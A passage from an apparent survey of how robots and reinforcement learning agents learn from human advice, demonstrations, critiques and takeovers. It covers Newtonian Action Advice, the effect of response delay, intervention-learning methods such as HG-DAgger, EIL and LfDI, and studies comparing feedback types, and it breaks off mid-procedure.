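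Samantha Krening's algorithm in *Newtonian Action Advice* makes each instruction last longer. The name comes from Newton's laws of motion: advice is like a push that keeps an object moving until friction stops it. At every time step the program does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has spoken. If she has, it stores her action for the current state, replacing any advice already stored there.
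2. If she has spoken within the last S steps, it takes the action she named. It also stores that action for the current state if nothing is stored there yet.
3. Otherwise, if the current state has stored advice, it follows that.
4. If there is no advice to follow, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the action.
5. It takes the action, and the reinforcement learning algorithm updates its estimates from the environment's reward.

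New advice replaces the old advice immediately, even if the old advice has steps left to run. The agent could sometimes explore instead of following stored advice, but Krening found that this frustrated people because the agent seemed to disregard them.

In the test task, set on a grid in Minecraft, the agent had to find an injured person and take him to an exit. With S = 5, a simulated trainer said "down" at the start and "right" later, and the agent went five steps in each direction, finishing in 10 steps with a reward of 102. It repeated this route in every later episode without further advice because it had stored an action for each square along it. With S = 1, the trainer would have needed to give ten instructions. When the trainer preferred a 12-step route that avoided a radiation leak, it needed only four words to guide the agent along it. That route earned 100, slightly less than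 the shortest route.

To choose S, the designer multiplies the desired time between instructions by the number of steps per second. Krening suggests starting with two to eight seconds. For the Mountain Car agent, that would be 13 to 53 steps.

Agents can also follow a piece of advice for too long. When the simulated trainer had advice for every square but gave it on only 20% of steps, agents with S = 5 started better than agents with S = 1 but ended up worse. They had kept following an instruction into a square next to a wall, stored it for that square, and kept walking into the wall in later episodes. Krening treats this mainly as a flaw in the simulated trainer, because a person would notice and say something. The algorithm has done better than critique in comparisons, both in simulation and with people.

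The published pseudocode has another weakness, which could affect even an attentive person. Her advice replaces an older entry only in the state where she gives it. Suppose the program has stored "left" along a whole corridor, and at the left end she now says "right". The agent walks right, but only the entry for the first square changes. On the next run it steps right, then left, and keeps alternating until she gives new advice. Replacing the entries along the whole path would fix this, but a single mistaken instruction could then erase a lot of good advice.

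### Why lateness often matters less

A trainer who gives advice needs time to react, just as a critic does. In Mountain Car, this delay usually harms advice less than it harms critiques, because neighbouring states tend to have the same correct action.

The right action is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so it changes only when the car turns around. How often that happens follows from the equations of motion. Let y be the distance from the lowest point of the valley. Near the bottom, the hill changes the car's velocity by about −0.0075y per step, like a spring pulling it back. The time from one turn to the next is then

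$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{0.0075}} \approx 36 \text{ steps}$$

or about 5.4 seconds at 150 milliseconds per step. Wider swings take longer.

Suppose a trainer sees the car rolling left, decides on "left", and takes half a second to say it. If she decides at a random moment in the swing, the car will have turned around before the agent receives the advice in about 9% of cases (0.5/5.4). In the other 91%, the agent follows the advice in a slightly different state from the one she saw, but "left" is correct in both.

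A critique that is half a second late refers to an action three or four steps back, and an untrained agent that picks at random among three actions has only a one-in-three chance of taking that same action when the critique arrives. Delay does less harm to advice, because whether advice is correct depends only on the state, which changes slowly here, and not on the agent's action, which can change at every step. TAMER's credit formula reduces the problem for critiques. Training does too, because once an agent has learned to hold one action through a whole swing, a late critique is less likely to be applied to the wrong action.

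The argument fails when the correct action changes. If "left" arrives just after the car has begun rolling right, the agent pushes against the car's motion. With S = 1, this lasts one step, but with S = 33, or five seconds, it lasts nearly the whole swing. In the spring approximation, pushing with the motion for a full swing widens the next swing by about 0.27 units of position, and pushing against it narrows the next swing by the same amount. The late instruction would therefore put the car almost two swings behind, or about 11 seconds.

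The trainer can limit the loss by quickly saying "right". But the program has already stored "left" for the states in between, and it will brake there again whenever the car comes back. (Position and velocity are continuous, so in practice it would store advice for small ranges of each.)

Because advice persists, trainers may also speak mostly when the action has to change. "Right" is then correct when it arrives, but the agent has already continued the old action for a few steps too long. This delay hardly affects the car, which is almost standing still when it turns. In a maze, the agent would overshoot the corner, and on the floating race track it could drive off the edge. A trainer who sees the change coming can speak early, which a critic can't do.

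Recorded demonstrations contain the same kind of error. If the driver notices each turn half a second late, the recording has the wrong key for the first three or four steps of every swing, and a policy cloned from it will also switch late.

### Hands and controls

A correctly timed action helps only if the person can produce it. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm in three ways: moving the arm by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The robot then repeated each of the 168 recorded demonstrations, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of repeats that worked and the average demonstration length.

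| Task | Moving the arm by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe, then put the probe in a bowl | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable twice around a fixture | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The joystick worked very well for the peg, which needed little more than a straight grasp from above. It was slow when people had to turn the gripper precisely, because they had to split the motion into separate shifts and rotations. Each success rate comes from only 16 or 24 recordings, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

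Cable wrapping was hard with all three. The participants knew what they were trying to do, and most failures were slipped grasps, imprecise alignment or unfinished wrapping. Anyone could judge the result by counting the loops, so this task is easier for people to critique than to demonstrate.

Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, found similar trouble with a simulated arm that had to push a cube past an obstacle. Twenty-six people practised with a joystick for up to five minutes and later gave ten successful demonstrations from starting positions that the program chose. The median participant failed five times when the program began with easy positions and gradually made them harder, and eleven times when it chose positions where its own predictions were least reliable. Many participants blamed the joystick, but Hou and colleagues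 also suggest that jumping between unrelated situations makes demonstrating harder.

People must also know which situations to demonstrate. The participants chose their own starting positions before and after the guided session. In the easy-to-hard group, the robot's final success rate rose by a median of 15 percentage points from the first set of demonstrations to the second, while the median change in the other group was zero. Some of the gain may come from practice, but both groups practiced.

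### Copied mistakes

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct. In Vanc and colleagues' study, demonstrations with long hesitations, repeated turning of the gripper or a missing final step were less likely to work when the robot repeated them. An occasional slip can have little effect on a policy fitted to many recordings, but the policy will copy a habit that most demonstrators share.

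When a person pauses to think during a demonstration, the recording pairs an unchanging state with "do nothing". A policy whose only input is the current state can't track how long it has been waiting, so if it copies the pause exactly, it may never move again.

### What the action was for

A demonstration also doesn't show why the person chose the action. Suppose someone steers a robot around a rug. She may want to keep the rug clean, or she may think the robot would get stuck on it. The recording is the same either way, but a robot with wheels big enough to cross the rug should avoid it only if she wants to keep it clean.

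Mountain Car has the same ambiguity. The driver reverses only because the engine is weak. If a new engine added 0.003 to the velocity per step, more than the 0.0025 the hill takes away, the car could drive straight to the top, but a policy cloned from the old recordings would still begin by reversing.

An agent can try to work out the goal instead of copying the actions, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show how the surroundings limit this. They describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of floor. Let Φ(ξ) be the feature totals along a route ξ, with later steps discounted, and let w be the unknown weights. If the expert takes route ξ*, then for every other route ξ′ from the same starting point

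$$w \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi^*) - \Phi(\xi')\right) \ge 0$$

Suppose that every route through a building crosses the same amount of carpet at the same time. The carpet entry in the difference is always zero, so the demonstrations are consistent with any weight for carpet. In another building, where the robot can choose between carpet and tile, it might choose wrongly. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment offers choices that the first one lacks. The theorem also covers preference comparisons, so switching to judgements doesn't remove the ambiguity.

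Demonstrations work well when the trainer has little time. In one small grid world, five demonstrations ruled out more candidate rewards than five comparisons, because each demonstration shows that a route is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, since they can also rank two bad routes or two routes with different starting points.

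The best results came from teaching in several well-chosen environments. In grid worlds, a program picked about four complementary layouts and gave demonstrations in them, and the agent learned a reward that led to optimal behaviour in layouts it had never seen. When the same number of demonstrations were spread uniformly at random, the agent fell well short of optimal behaviour. The teacher in these tests knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so a person would probably need more demonstrations. The person would also first have to realise that the layout of the room kept their demonstrations from showing part of what they wanted.

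## Late takeovers: when a human action is also a critique

When a person takes over from a running agent, her actions are an ordinary demonstration of what to do now. The takeover is also a critique, because it implies that something the agent had been doing was wrong. But the person hasn't marked which earlier actions made her step in, so response delay and credit assignment become problems again.

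In the earlier Mountain Car example, the car turns around too early and later stalls just short of the top. If the trainer takes over at the stall, she drives the car back for another run-up. The recording then shows how to recover from a stall, but it does not mark the early turn that caused the stall. If she had taken over as the car turned, the recording would have contained the right action for the state where the agent went wrong.

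### Learning only from the recovery

In *HG-DAgger*, a person watches the agent, takes control when she thinks it has entered an unsafe situation, and keeps control until the car or robot is safe again. The program records only her actions, so it learns nothing from what the agent did before she stepped in. It adds her actions to the earlier demonstrations and trains a new policy on all of them.

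The test task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method began with a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions and collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. By the paper's own account, there was too little driving for these differences to mean much statistically, and the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react.

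HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers to estimate which states are risky. It trains several networks, measures how much their chosen actions disagree at each takeover, and averages the last quarter of these measurements to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states below the threshold collided about a twelfth as often as cars that started above it. Late takeovers would probably push the threshold too high, because the program would measure the disagreement after the situation had worsened. Even a modest increase in the threshold made the program classify dangerous parts of the road as safe.

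Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Learning from Interventions* that a policy can be nearly optimal at copying recoveries and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

### Marking the steps before a takeover

Their own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), dates from 2020 and also learns from the agent's actions. It sorts each run into three groups. The agent's last few steps before a takeover are bad, its earlier steps are good enough, and the person's own actions are examples to copy. The program then learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action and takes the cheapest one. For a fixed threshold B, it minimises

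$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \max(0,\,Q(s,a)-B), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\,B-Q(s,a)), \qquad \ell_{\text{copy}} = \sum_{a'}\max\left(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\right)$$

The first term is positive when a good-enough action has a cost above B, and the second is positive when a bad action has a cost below B. The third is positive when some other action appears to have a lower cost than the one the person chose. HG-DAgger in effect uses only the third term.

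Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale robot car. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, and the expert usually reacted in much less time than that.

On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. But the final HG-DAgger policy's steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, because it had mostly copied sudden swerves away from walls. In simulation, EIL learned faster than the other methods. The real-world test used one expert, whom the researchers had told to be as consistent as possible.

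The guarantee for EIL also covers an agent that receives only the critique, for example when a person can press an emergency stop but can't steer. However, the person has to press it often enough. In simulation, an expert who tolerated too much rarely stepped in, and the agent learned little.

### Why a longer delay breaks the labels

EIL works if the mistake falls within the marked steps and most of the other marked steps are also bad. Suppose instead that the agent makes one mistake and the person takes over 20 steps later. With a five-step window, the program marks five harmless actions as bad and the mistake itself as good enough. With a 30-step window, it marks the mistake as bad along with 29 harmless actions.

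Some of these wrong labels cancel out, because the same harmless actions also occur in runs without a takeover, where the program marks them as good. Others remain, such as those on the agent's attempts to steer back after drifting off the road. These attempts happen mostly in the seconds before a takeover, so the program may learn to avoid them.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tried EIL on late takeovers. Marking all of the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside a short window as good. For their final comparison, they counted only steps more than 30 steps before a takeover as good.

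### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), starts from a model of when people step in. It assumes that the person privately assigns a cost c* to each action and takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds her threshold α:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose a car drifts sideways and incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step. A person who takes over when the total penalty exceeds 1 does so after 11 steps, and a distracted or trusting person with a threshold of 2 does so after 21. If the car suddenly does something with a penalty of 3, both take over immediately.

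The program can't observe the threshold, so the person reports it on a four-level scale, either after each takeover or once all the runs are over.

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a small drift |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | It will crash unless the person acts at once |
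| 4 | It has crashed, or the person can no longer prevent a crash |

The levels describe how bad things had become, which is easier to judge than the number of seconds that had passed.

The program uses these levels to compare stretches of behaviour. Suppose stretch A led to a takeover at level α_A, while the person let stretch B continue at level α_B. If α_A is at least as high as α_B, then

$$\text{cost of } A \;>\; \alpha_A \;\ge\; \alpha_B \;\ge\; \text{cost of } B$$

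If she was more tolerant during B, the program draws no conclusion, because B may contain a serious mistake that she let pass.

A cost function c(s, a) is then fitted to these pairs with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for preference comparisons, with costs in place of rewards. The formula applies to the total cost of each stretch, so one high-cost action can explain a takeover even if the other steps were not bad. The person never has to compare two clips, since each pair follows from when she stepped in and how late she was.

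Comparisons alone don't fix the overall level of the costs, just as they don't fix the level of rewards. LfDI therefore also takes actions a* that the expert chose, adds random noise ε, and trains the cost function to predict the size of the noise:

$$L_{\text{expert}} = \left(c(s,\,a^*+\epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\right)^2$$

The expert's own action then receives a penalty of about zero, and actions further from it receive larger penalties. This should also avoid penalizing an action such as steering back onto the road, because the person does the same after taking over.

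Finally, the program trains a new policy π with the loss

$$L_\pi = c(s,\pi(s))^2 + \lVert \pi(s)-a^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta_\pi\rVert^2$$

The first term applies in every recorded state and favours low-cost actions. The second applies only where the expert acted and favours copying them. The third keeps the policy's parameters θ small. The first term lets the agent learn from the moments before a takeover, when nobody showed it what to do. This term includes only the cost of the current action, much as TAMER uses only the next signal, so the agent avoids an early mistake only if the cost function has assigned that mistake a high cost.

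### What the delay costs, and how much LfDI recovers

The clearest evidence that late takeovers do harm comes from Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints. People can't control it well enough to take over, so a program acted as the expert and stepped in when the agent's actions had differed enough from its own. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three datasets, and its average reward was 4165 with short delays, 3714 with average delays and 3343 with long ones. The datasets were the same size and the expert was equally skilled in each, so the difference comes from when the expert stepped in.

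With the long-delay data, LfDI reached 3863. This recovered about 60% of the loss, but HG-DAgger still did better when takeovers were prompt. An agent that learned from preference comparisons reached 3739. LfDI's lead over that agent is small compared with the spread in both results, which was over 300.

Human experts supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. The agent had to get as far as possible along a busy highway in 500 steps, cross a roundabout, or turn left at an intersection. Runs ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The comparison method received the same recordings as the other methods, plus as many preference comparisons as there were takeovers, from 800 on the roundabout to 2,200 on the highway.

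| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Preference comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

LfDI's advantage is large only on the highway, where it also had the most takeovers to learn from. At the intersection it made driving somewhat safer without getting more cars across, perhaps because other cars often crashed into each other and blocked the road. EIL drove fastest on the highway, but all of its runs there ended early. Zhu and colleagues think it had learned to treat risky driving as acceptable when people had been slow to interrupt it.

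LfDI also used extra runs that nobody supervised, with every crash automatically labelled level 4. It still travelled 833 units without these runs, but without the noise term it travelled only 381 and nearly always ended early.

The method depends on people reporting how late they were. During data collection, the experts received a target level that rose as the agent improved. When the program used these targets in place of the experts' own reports, the distance on the highway fell from 928 to 706, which still beat the other methods. Some of the lateness was deliberate because of the targets, but the experts were often late without trying to be, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

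### Blaming the right steps on real robots

Several methods for real robots also treat the moments before a takeover as suspect, without asking the person how late she was. The simplest approach is to give those moments little weight in training. Sirius, from *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), does this when it clones a policy from mixed human and robot data. The robot doesn't copy its own mistakes, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either.

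Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward instead. If t is the last step before the takeover, the reward i steps earlier becomes

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - 0.05 \times 0.6^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2$$

The three penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, compared with a reward of 10 for success. At seven steps per second, the penalized steps span less than half a second. However, they don't have to include the mistake itself, because reinforcement learning carries the expected penalty back to earlier actions.

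In an easy task where a robot arm inserted a peg into a hole, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed help. But success was only 20% when the robot didn't imitate the human's actions, so in this task the demonstration in a takeover mattered more than the critique.

Using a fixed window still means assuming that people are about equally late each time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method meant to find the bad stretch in each run. A model trained on 20 demonstrations uses camera images and the robot's position to estimate how much of the task is complete. When the estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps, the program marks the start of a bad stretch, which ends when progress resumes or the person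 takes over.

PACT then lowers the estimated value of the actions in that stretch, with the largest correction near the end. The correction depends on how much higher the robot's estimated value is for its own action than for the human's at the moment of the takeover, and is zero if the human's action already has the higher estimate.

Across five real tasks, PACT raised average success from 58% to 82.5% compared with a standard method that treats all steps alike. Human control fell from 47% of steps to 32%. In the one task where the researchers removed parts of the method, success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60% without the correction, and to 80% without the part that pulls the policy towards the human's action. This is the opposite of the Res-HIL result, so the task and what else the robot learns from probably affect which half of a takeover matters more.

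PACT's weak point is tasks where progress isn't steady or movements repeat. Mountain Car, with its rocking back and forth, has both problems.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a bonus for every step under human control, so that it explores what the person showed it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus also raises the value of whatever leads to a takeover, including the robot's mistake. *Q-OIL* therefore keeps two value estimates. It guides the policy with one that includes the bonus, but calculates all future rewards from one that leaves it out. In simulations with a single estimate, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

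### When people step in

These methods all rest on assumptions about why people take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked some of them by having eight people supervise a simulated robot arm in three tasks, which gave about 40,000 steps of human control. The researchers judged each action with a separately trained reference policy. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps was worse. People seemed to react to a robot that had stopped making progress. This is closer to LfDI's idea, in which errors add up over a window, than to the idea that one bad action triggers a takeover.

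Progress predicts individual takeovers only weakly, though. On new data, a model based on progress predicted 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. For a model based on the quality of the latest action, the figures were 45% and 11%. Participants were asked to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may also help explain why progress was the better predictor.

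The same data suggest that the human's action is not always better. Depending on the participant, it scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal. Some participants may just have been using a different strategy from the reference policy. By contrast, PACT assumes that the human's action is better at every takeover, and LfDI assigns no cost to anything the expert does.

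Zhu and colleagues expect people to step in later as they come to trust an improving agent. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected something similar but found the reverse. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it was going wrong. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

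When the robot moved efficiently, people corrected the capable one after 13.5 seconds on average and the incapable one after 14.3. They failed to correct 11% of the incapable robot's errors and 3% of the capable robot's. In trials where the robot would have succeeded without help, they corrected the capable one 10% of the time and the incapable one 2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

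Participants missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as another explanation, even though the incapable robot needed three times as many corrections. The timing result is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated every trial as independent, although many came from the same person. The robot also never improved, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone watches an agent get better. The missed errors are the bigger worry for EIL because it would label each of them good enough.

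People can also step in before anything has gone wrong. *MILE* (2025) models a person as deciding whether to intervene by predicting what the robot will do next and weighing the effort of taking over. If a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, the person may grab the arm even if it was about to stop. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) starts from the observation that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of a task, and hand back control once it is through. In both cases the robot's previous actions may have been fine, and if so, penalizing them would be a mistake.

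Some recent systems rely less on the person's timing. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model of when the person would step in and has the robot ask for help when the model predicts a takeover. The model also learns to anticipate later mistakes, because only copying a slow supervisor would make the robot ask too late. *UniIntervene++* (2026) leaves both the timing and the correction to a second learned agent, though a human can still take over if that fails. But when the robot asks for help, the timing no longer shows that a person disliked what it was doing, so the robot gets a demonstration without the critique.

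## Which feedback trains the better agent

A takeover gives the agent a demonstration and a critique together, so it is hard to tell which of them teaches more. Other experiments separate the two by training one agent with each and comparing how well the agents perform. Most of these comparisons date from 2011 to 2022, and those with human trainers involved few people. Later ones mostly use simulated trainers. Agents trained with demonstrations or advice usually perform better than those trained with critiques, but how much better depends heavily on the design of the experiment.

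### One set of answers, used two ways

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening compared her advice algorithm with Advise, which learns by counting "right" and "wrong" labels, on the Minecraft rescue task described earlier. She listed a correct direction for every square, and a simulated trainer used this list to teach both agents. It gave the advice agent the listed direction, and told the critique agent "good" if it had moved in that direction and "bad" otherwise. Both agents also learned from the game's reward, using the same underlying algorithm.

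The advice agent learned faster with input on 20% of steps than the critique agent did with input on 98%. (The paper prints the rule for random input with its inequality reversed, which would turn 20% into 80% and 98% into 2%. This is probably a misprint, since the advice agents earned more reward as the setting rose.)

The difference in information per signal doesn't explain this result. With four directions, a piece of advice carries up to 2 bits, so advice on 20% of steps supplies about 0.4 bits per step. An untrained agent that moves at random picks the listed direction a quarter of the time, so a critique carries about 0.81 bits, and critiques on 98% of steps supply about 0.8 bits per step. The critique agent therefore received about twice as much information as the advice agent at the start of training.

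A more likely explanation is that the two algorithms rely on the trainer to different degrees. The advice agent follows an instruction immediately and repeats the action whenever it returns to the same square. Advise treats each label as possibly mistaken. If it assumes that 80% of labels are correct, a single "right" label raises the probability of the labeled direction from 25% to only 57%. The simulated trainer never made a mistake, which favored the agent that relied on it completely. A careless trainer would hurt the advice agent's performance more than Advise's.

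Krening writes that with real people neither agent is guaranteed to do better, because both depend on what the person tells them. But advice also produced the better agents in her trial with 24 people.

### People who taught both ways

Knox, Taylor and Stone's *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2011) reported what they believed was the first study focused on comparing ways of teaching such agents. Sixteen students in a first-semester computing course taught agents Mountain Car and Cart Pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Each student used both demonstrations and critiques, in random order, and practised each beforehand. Neither agent used the game's reward. Both used the same kind of model, which bases its prediction for a new situation on the most similar recorded examples.

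Agents taught by demonstration did better in both tasks. But this was a small pilot study without significance tests, and several design details seemed to affect the gap. When Knox and colleagues looked only at the method each student had used second, there was almost no difference. Demonstrating first may have taught students how the task worked, which made them better critics. But only four students gave critiques second in Mountain Car, and two in Cart Pole.

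After eleven students had finished, the researchers began telling students to give critiques more often. Agents trained on critiques then did better, but so did agents trained on demonstrations. The later students may have been better teachers. Preparation probably mattered too. In the 2009 TAMER trials, trainers had more preparation and were told the high scores to beat, and their Mountain Car agents came much closer to the demonstrators' level during training.

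The study also compared each agent's performance during teaching with its performance afterwards. In Mountain Car, policies learned from demonstrations consistently did much worse than the demonstrations. The students couldn't see this while teaching because they were driving the car the whole time. Policies learned from critiques did at least as well afterwards as they had during teaching, so those students could judge fairly well what the agent had learned by watching it.

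Kircher's master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback* (2019), compared action advice with critiques in several tasks. The critique agents used TAMER, and the advice agents learned a similar model of which action the trainer would advise. In the first Mountain Car study, five people each trained three agents per method for seven attempts, or about a minute and a half of driving. In the second, five other people did the same with a different encoding of states and actions. Kircher also trained agents in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft without crashing, and later had two novices try it. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded without further help.

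| Task | Trainers | Advice | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, first study | 5 people | 90.2% | 18.4% |
| Mountain Car, second study | 5 other people | 75% | 72% |
| Lunar Lander, human input only | Kircher | 83.6% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander, with the game's reward | Kircher | 41–48% | 7–12% |
| Lunar Lander, with the game's reward | 2 novices, 2 tries each | 0–1%, and 44% once | 0–1% |

In the first Mountain Car study, people gave about the same number of signals with each method, so the amount of teaching doesn't explain the gap. Agents trained with advice also earned significantly more reward during training, but the significance test treats the fifteen pairs of runs as independent even though each person contributed three pairs.

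Almost all the Lunar Lander results come from one trainer, who had also written the software and practised with it. They still show that a skilled person could teach the game with advice in 30 attempts, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent succeeded 63.6% of the time after 200 attempts.

### What differs besides the feedback

The Mountain Car studies show how much the result can depend on the learning program. In the first study, agents trained on critiques often got stuck accelerating in one direction. Once the predicted approval for accelerating left had fallen far enough, the agent stopped doing it, so the trainer had no more chances to praise it for going left. For the second study, Kircher changed the encoding to make the agents more robust to bad feedback, and the critique agents' success rate rose from 18.4% to 72%. The advice agents' rate fell, perhaps because the new encoding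 was worse at representing what people had taught. People in the second study could also stop training early and had longer breaks between attempts, so the encoding may not explain the whole change.

Reaction time was presumably similar in both studies, so it can't explain the first gap by itself, but it may explain more in Lunar Lander. Kircher's program spread each critique over actions between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds old, or about eleven steps at Lunar Lander's speed. In Mountain Car, the right action usually stays the same over that many steps. A lander has to switch often between four actions, so a critique of one engine burst also affects several other actions.

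In a further experiment, five people taught a taxi to collect three passengers on a grid, avoid fires and reach a goal. An arrow showed the taxi's next planned move, and people judged that move before it happened, which removed most of the uncertainty about which action a critique referred to. They could give only 20 signals per attempt. At the slower of two speeds, 1.2 seconds per step, taxis taught with advice completed the task in an average of 7.2 of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.8 of 12 for those taught with critiques.

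The amount of information per signal probably mattered here because signals were scarce. Twenty pieces of advice, each naming one of four directions, carry up to 40 bits, while twenty right-or-wrong judgements of random moves carry about 16. Kircher points out that an unlucky trainer has to reject every wrong action before the agent tries the right one. The taxi also followed advice immediately, so each instruction moved it closer to the next passenger.

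The agent also has to remember advice. In Kircher's Mountain Car experiments, a simulated trainer gave input on 5% of steps. An agent that followed each instruction for a single step and then returned to its own policy learned barely faster than an agent without help. The car has to push in one direction for many steps to gain speed, so an occasional correct push achieves little. An agent that also learned to predict the advice was among the fastest learners. A comparison of critiques with advice would therefore favour critiques if the agent immediately forgot the advice.

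### What simulated trainers miss

With a simulated trainer, Kircher found almost no difference between advice and critiques in Mountain Car, whereas the first study with people found a gap of more than 70 percentage points. The simulated trainer applied the same rule throughout, so its agents never got stuck with one direction. Neither Krening nor Kircher describes giving the simulated trainer a reaction time, and leaving it out favours critiques because delay harms them more than advice.

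A simulated trainer can also misrepresent advice. Krening's persistent advice worked well with a few well-chosen instructions but badly when the simulated trainer gave advice at random moments.

People who give little advice tend to save it for the places where it matters, but the program was as likely to repeat "right" halfway along a corridor as to output "down" at the corner. Krening writes that she might have rejected persistent advice if she hadn't understood this limitation.

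She considers building more realistic simulated trainers but doubts that this would solve the problem. People teach in different ways, so one program couldn't stand in for all of them. A program can also give input that no person could or would give, and it doesn't get frustrated. She concludes that such algorithms also need tests with people.

### Agents that outplay their trainers

An agent that only copies demonstrations is unlikely to do much better than the person it copies. An agent trained on critiques isn't limited in this way, because people can recognise better play than they can produce.

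The best-known example is an experiment in *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), in which nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from its screen images. Each person first played two games to set a score for comparison, then practised giving critiques for ten minutes and trained a new agent for fifteen. Each person typically gave about 1,000 signals.

After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score passed their trainers' average. By the end, at fifteen minutes, it had also passed the average score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time.

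Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which also failed. Its linear model was probably too simple for raw images. Part of Deep TAMER's neural network had already learned from random play to summarise the game's images. Deep TAMER also stores every critique and learns from the stored ones every ten steps, although people gave a new one only about every 25 steps.

Bowling suits this kind of teaching because the trainer has few decisions to judge and sees the result within seconds. The player only positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it curve once. The trainers' own scores were easy to beat, since each had played only two games, so the comparison with the professional tester is more impressive. Warnell and colleagues didn't train an agent on demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't show that critiques work better than demonstrations.

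Later studies have mostly compared Deep TAMER with other ways of using judgements. *CREW* (2024) had 50 people train a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, and describes this as the largest study of real-time human-guided training at the time. Zhang and colleagues found that GUIDE did better than that version in two maze games but not in bowling.

People can also judge larger units of behaviour. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) presents SEED, a method in which a robot builds up a task from ready-made skills and a person judges its choices. Real robots learned three long tasks with SEED, while TAMER completed none of them with the same amount of feedback. People also gave better feedback in their second session than in their first, which fits the evidence that critics need practice.

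The case for critiques is clearest when nobody can demonstrate the task. For example, the joints of the backflipping robot described earlier would have been very hard to control by hand.

### Demonstrations first, judgements afterwards

An agent can first learn from demonstrations and then learn from human judgements to outperform the demonstrator. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the two in this order for nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

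They give two reasons for starting with demonstrations. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so clips of its play look much alike and comparing them teaches it little. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate, at a few hundred bits per hour by their estimate, so it is wasteful to use them for what a demonstration could show directly.

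Their training procedure works as follows:

1. An expert plays the game, and the agent learns to imitate the recordings.
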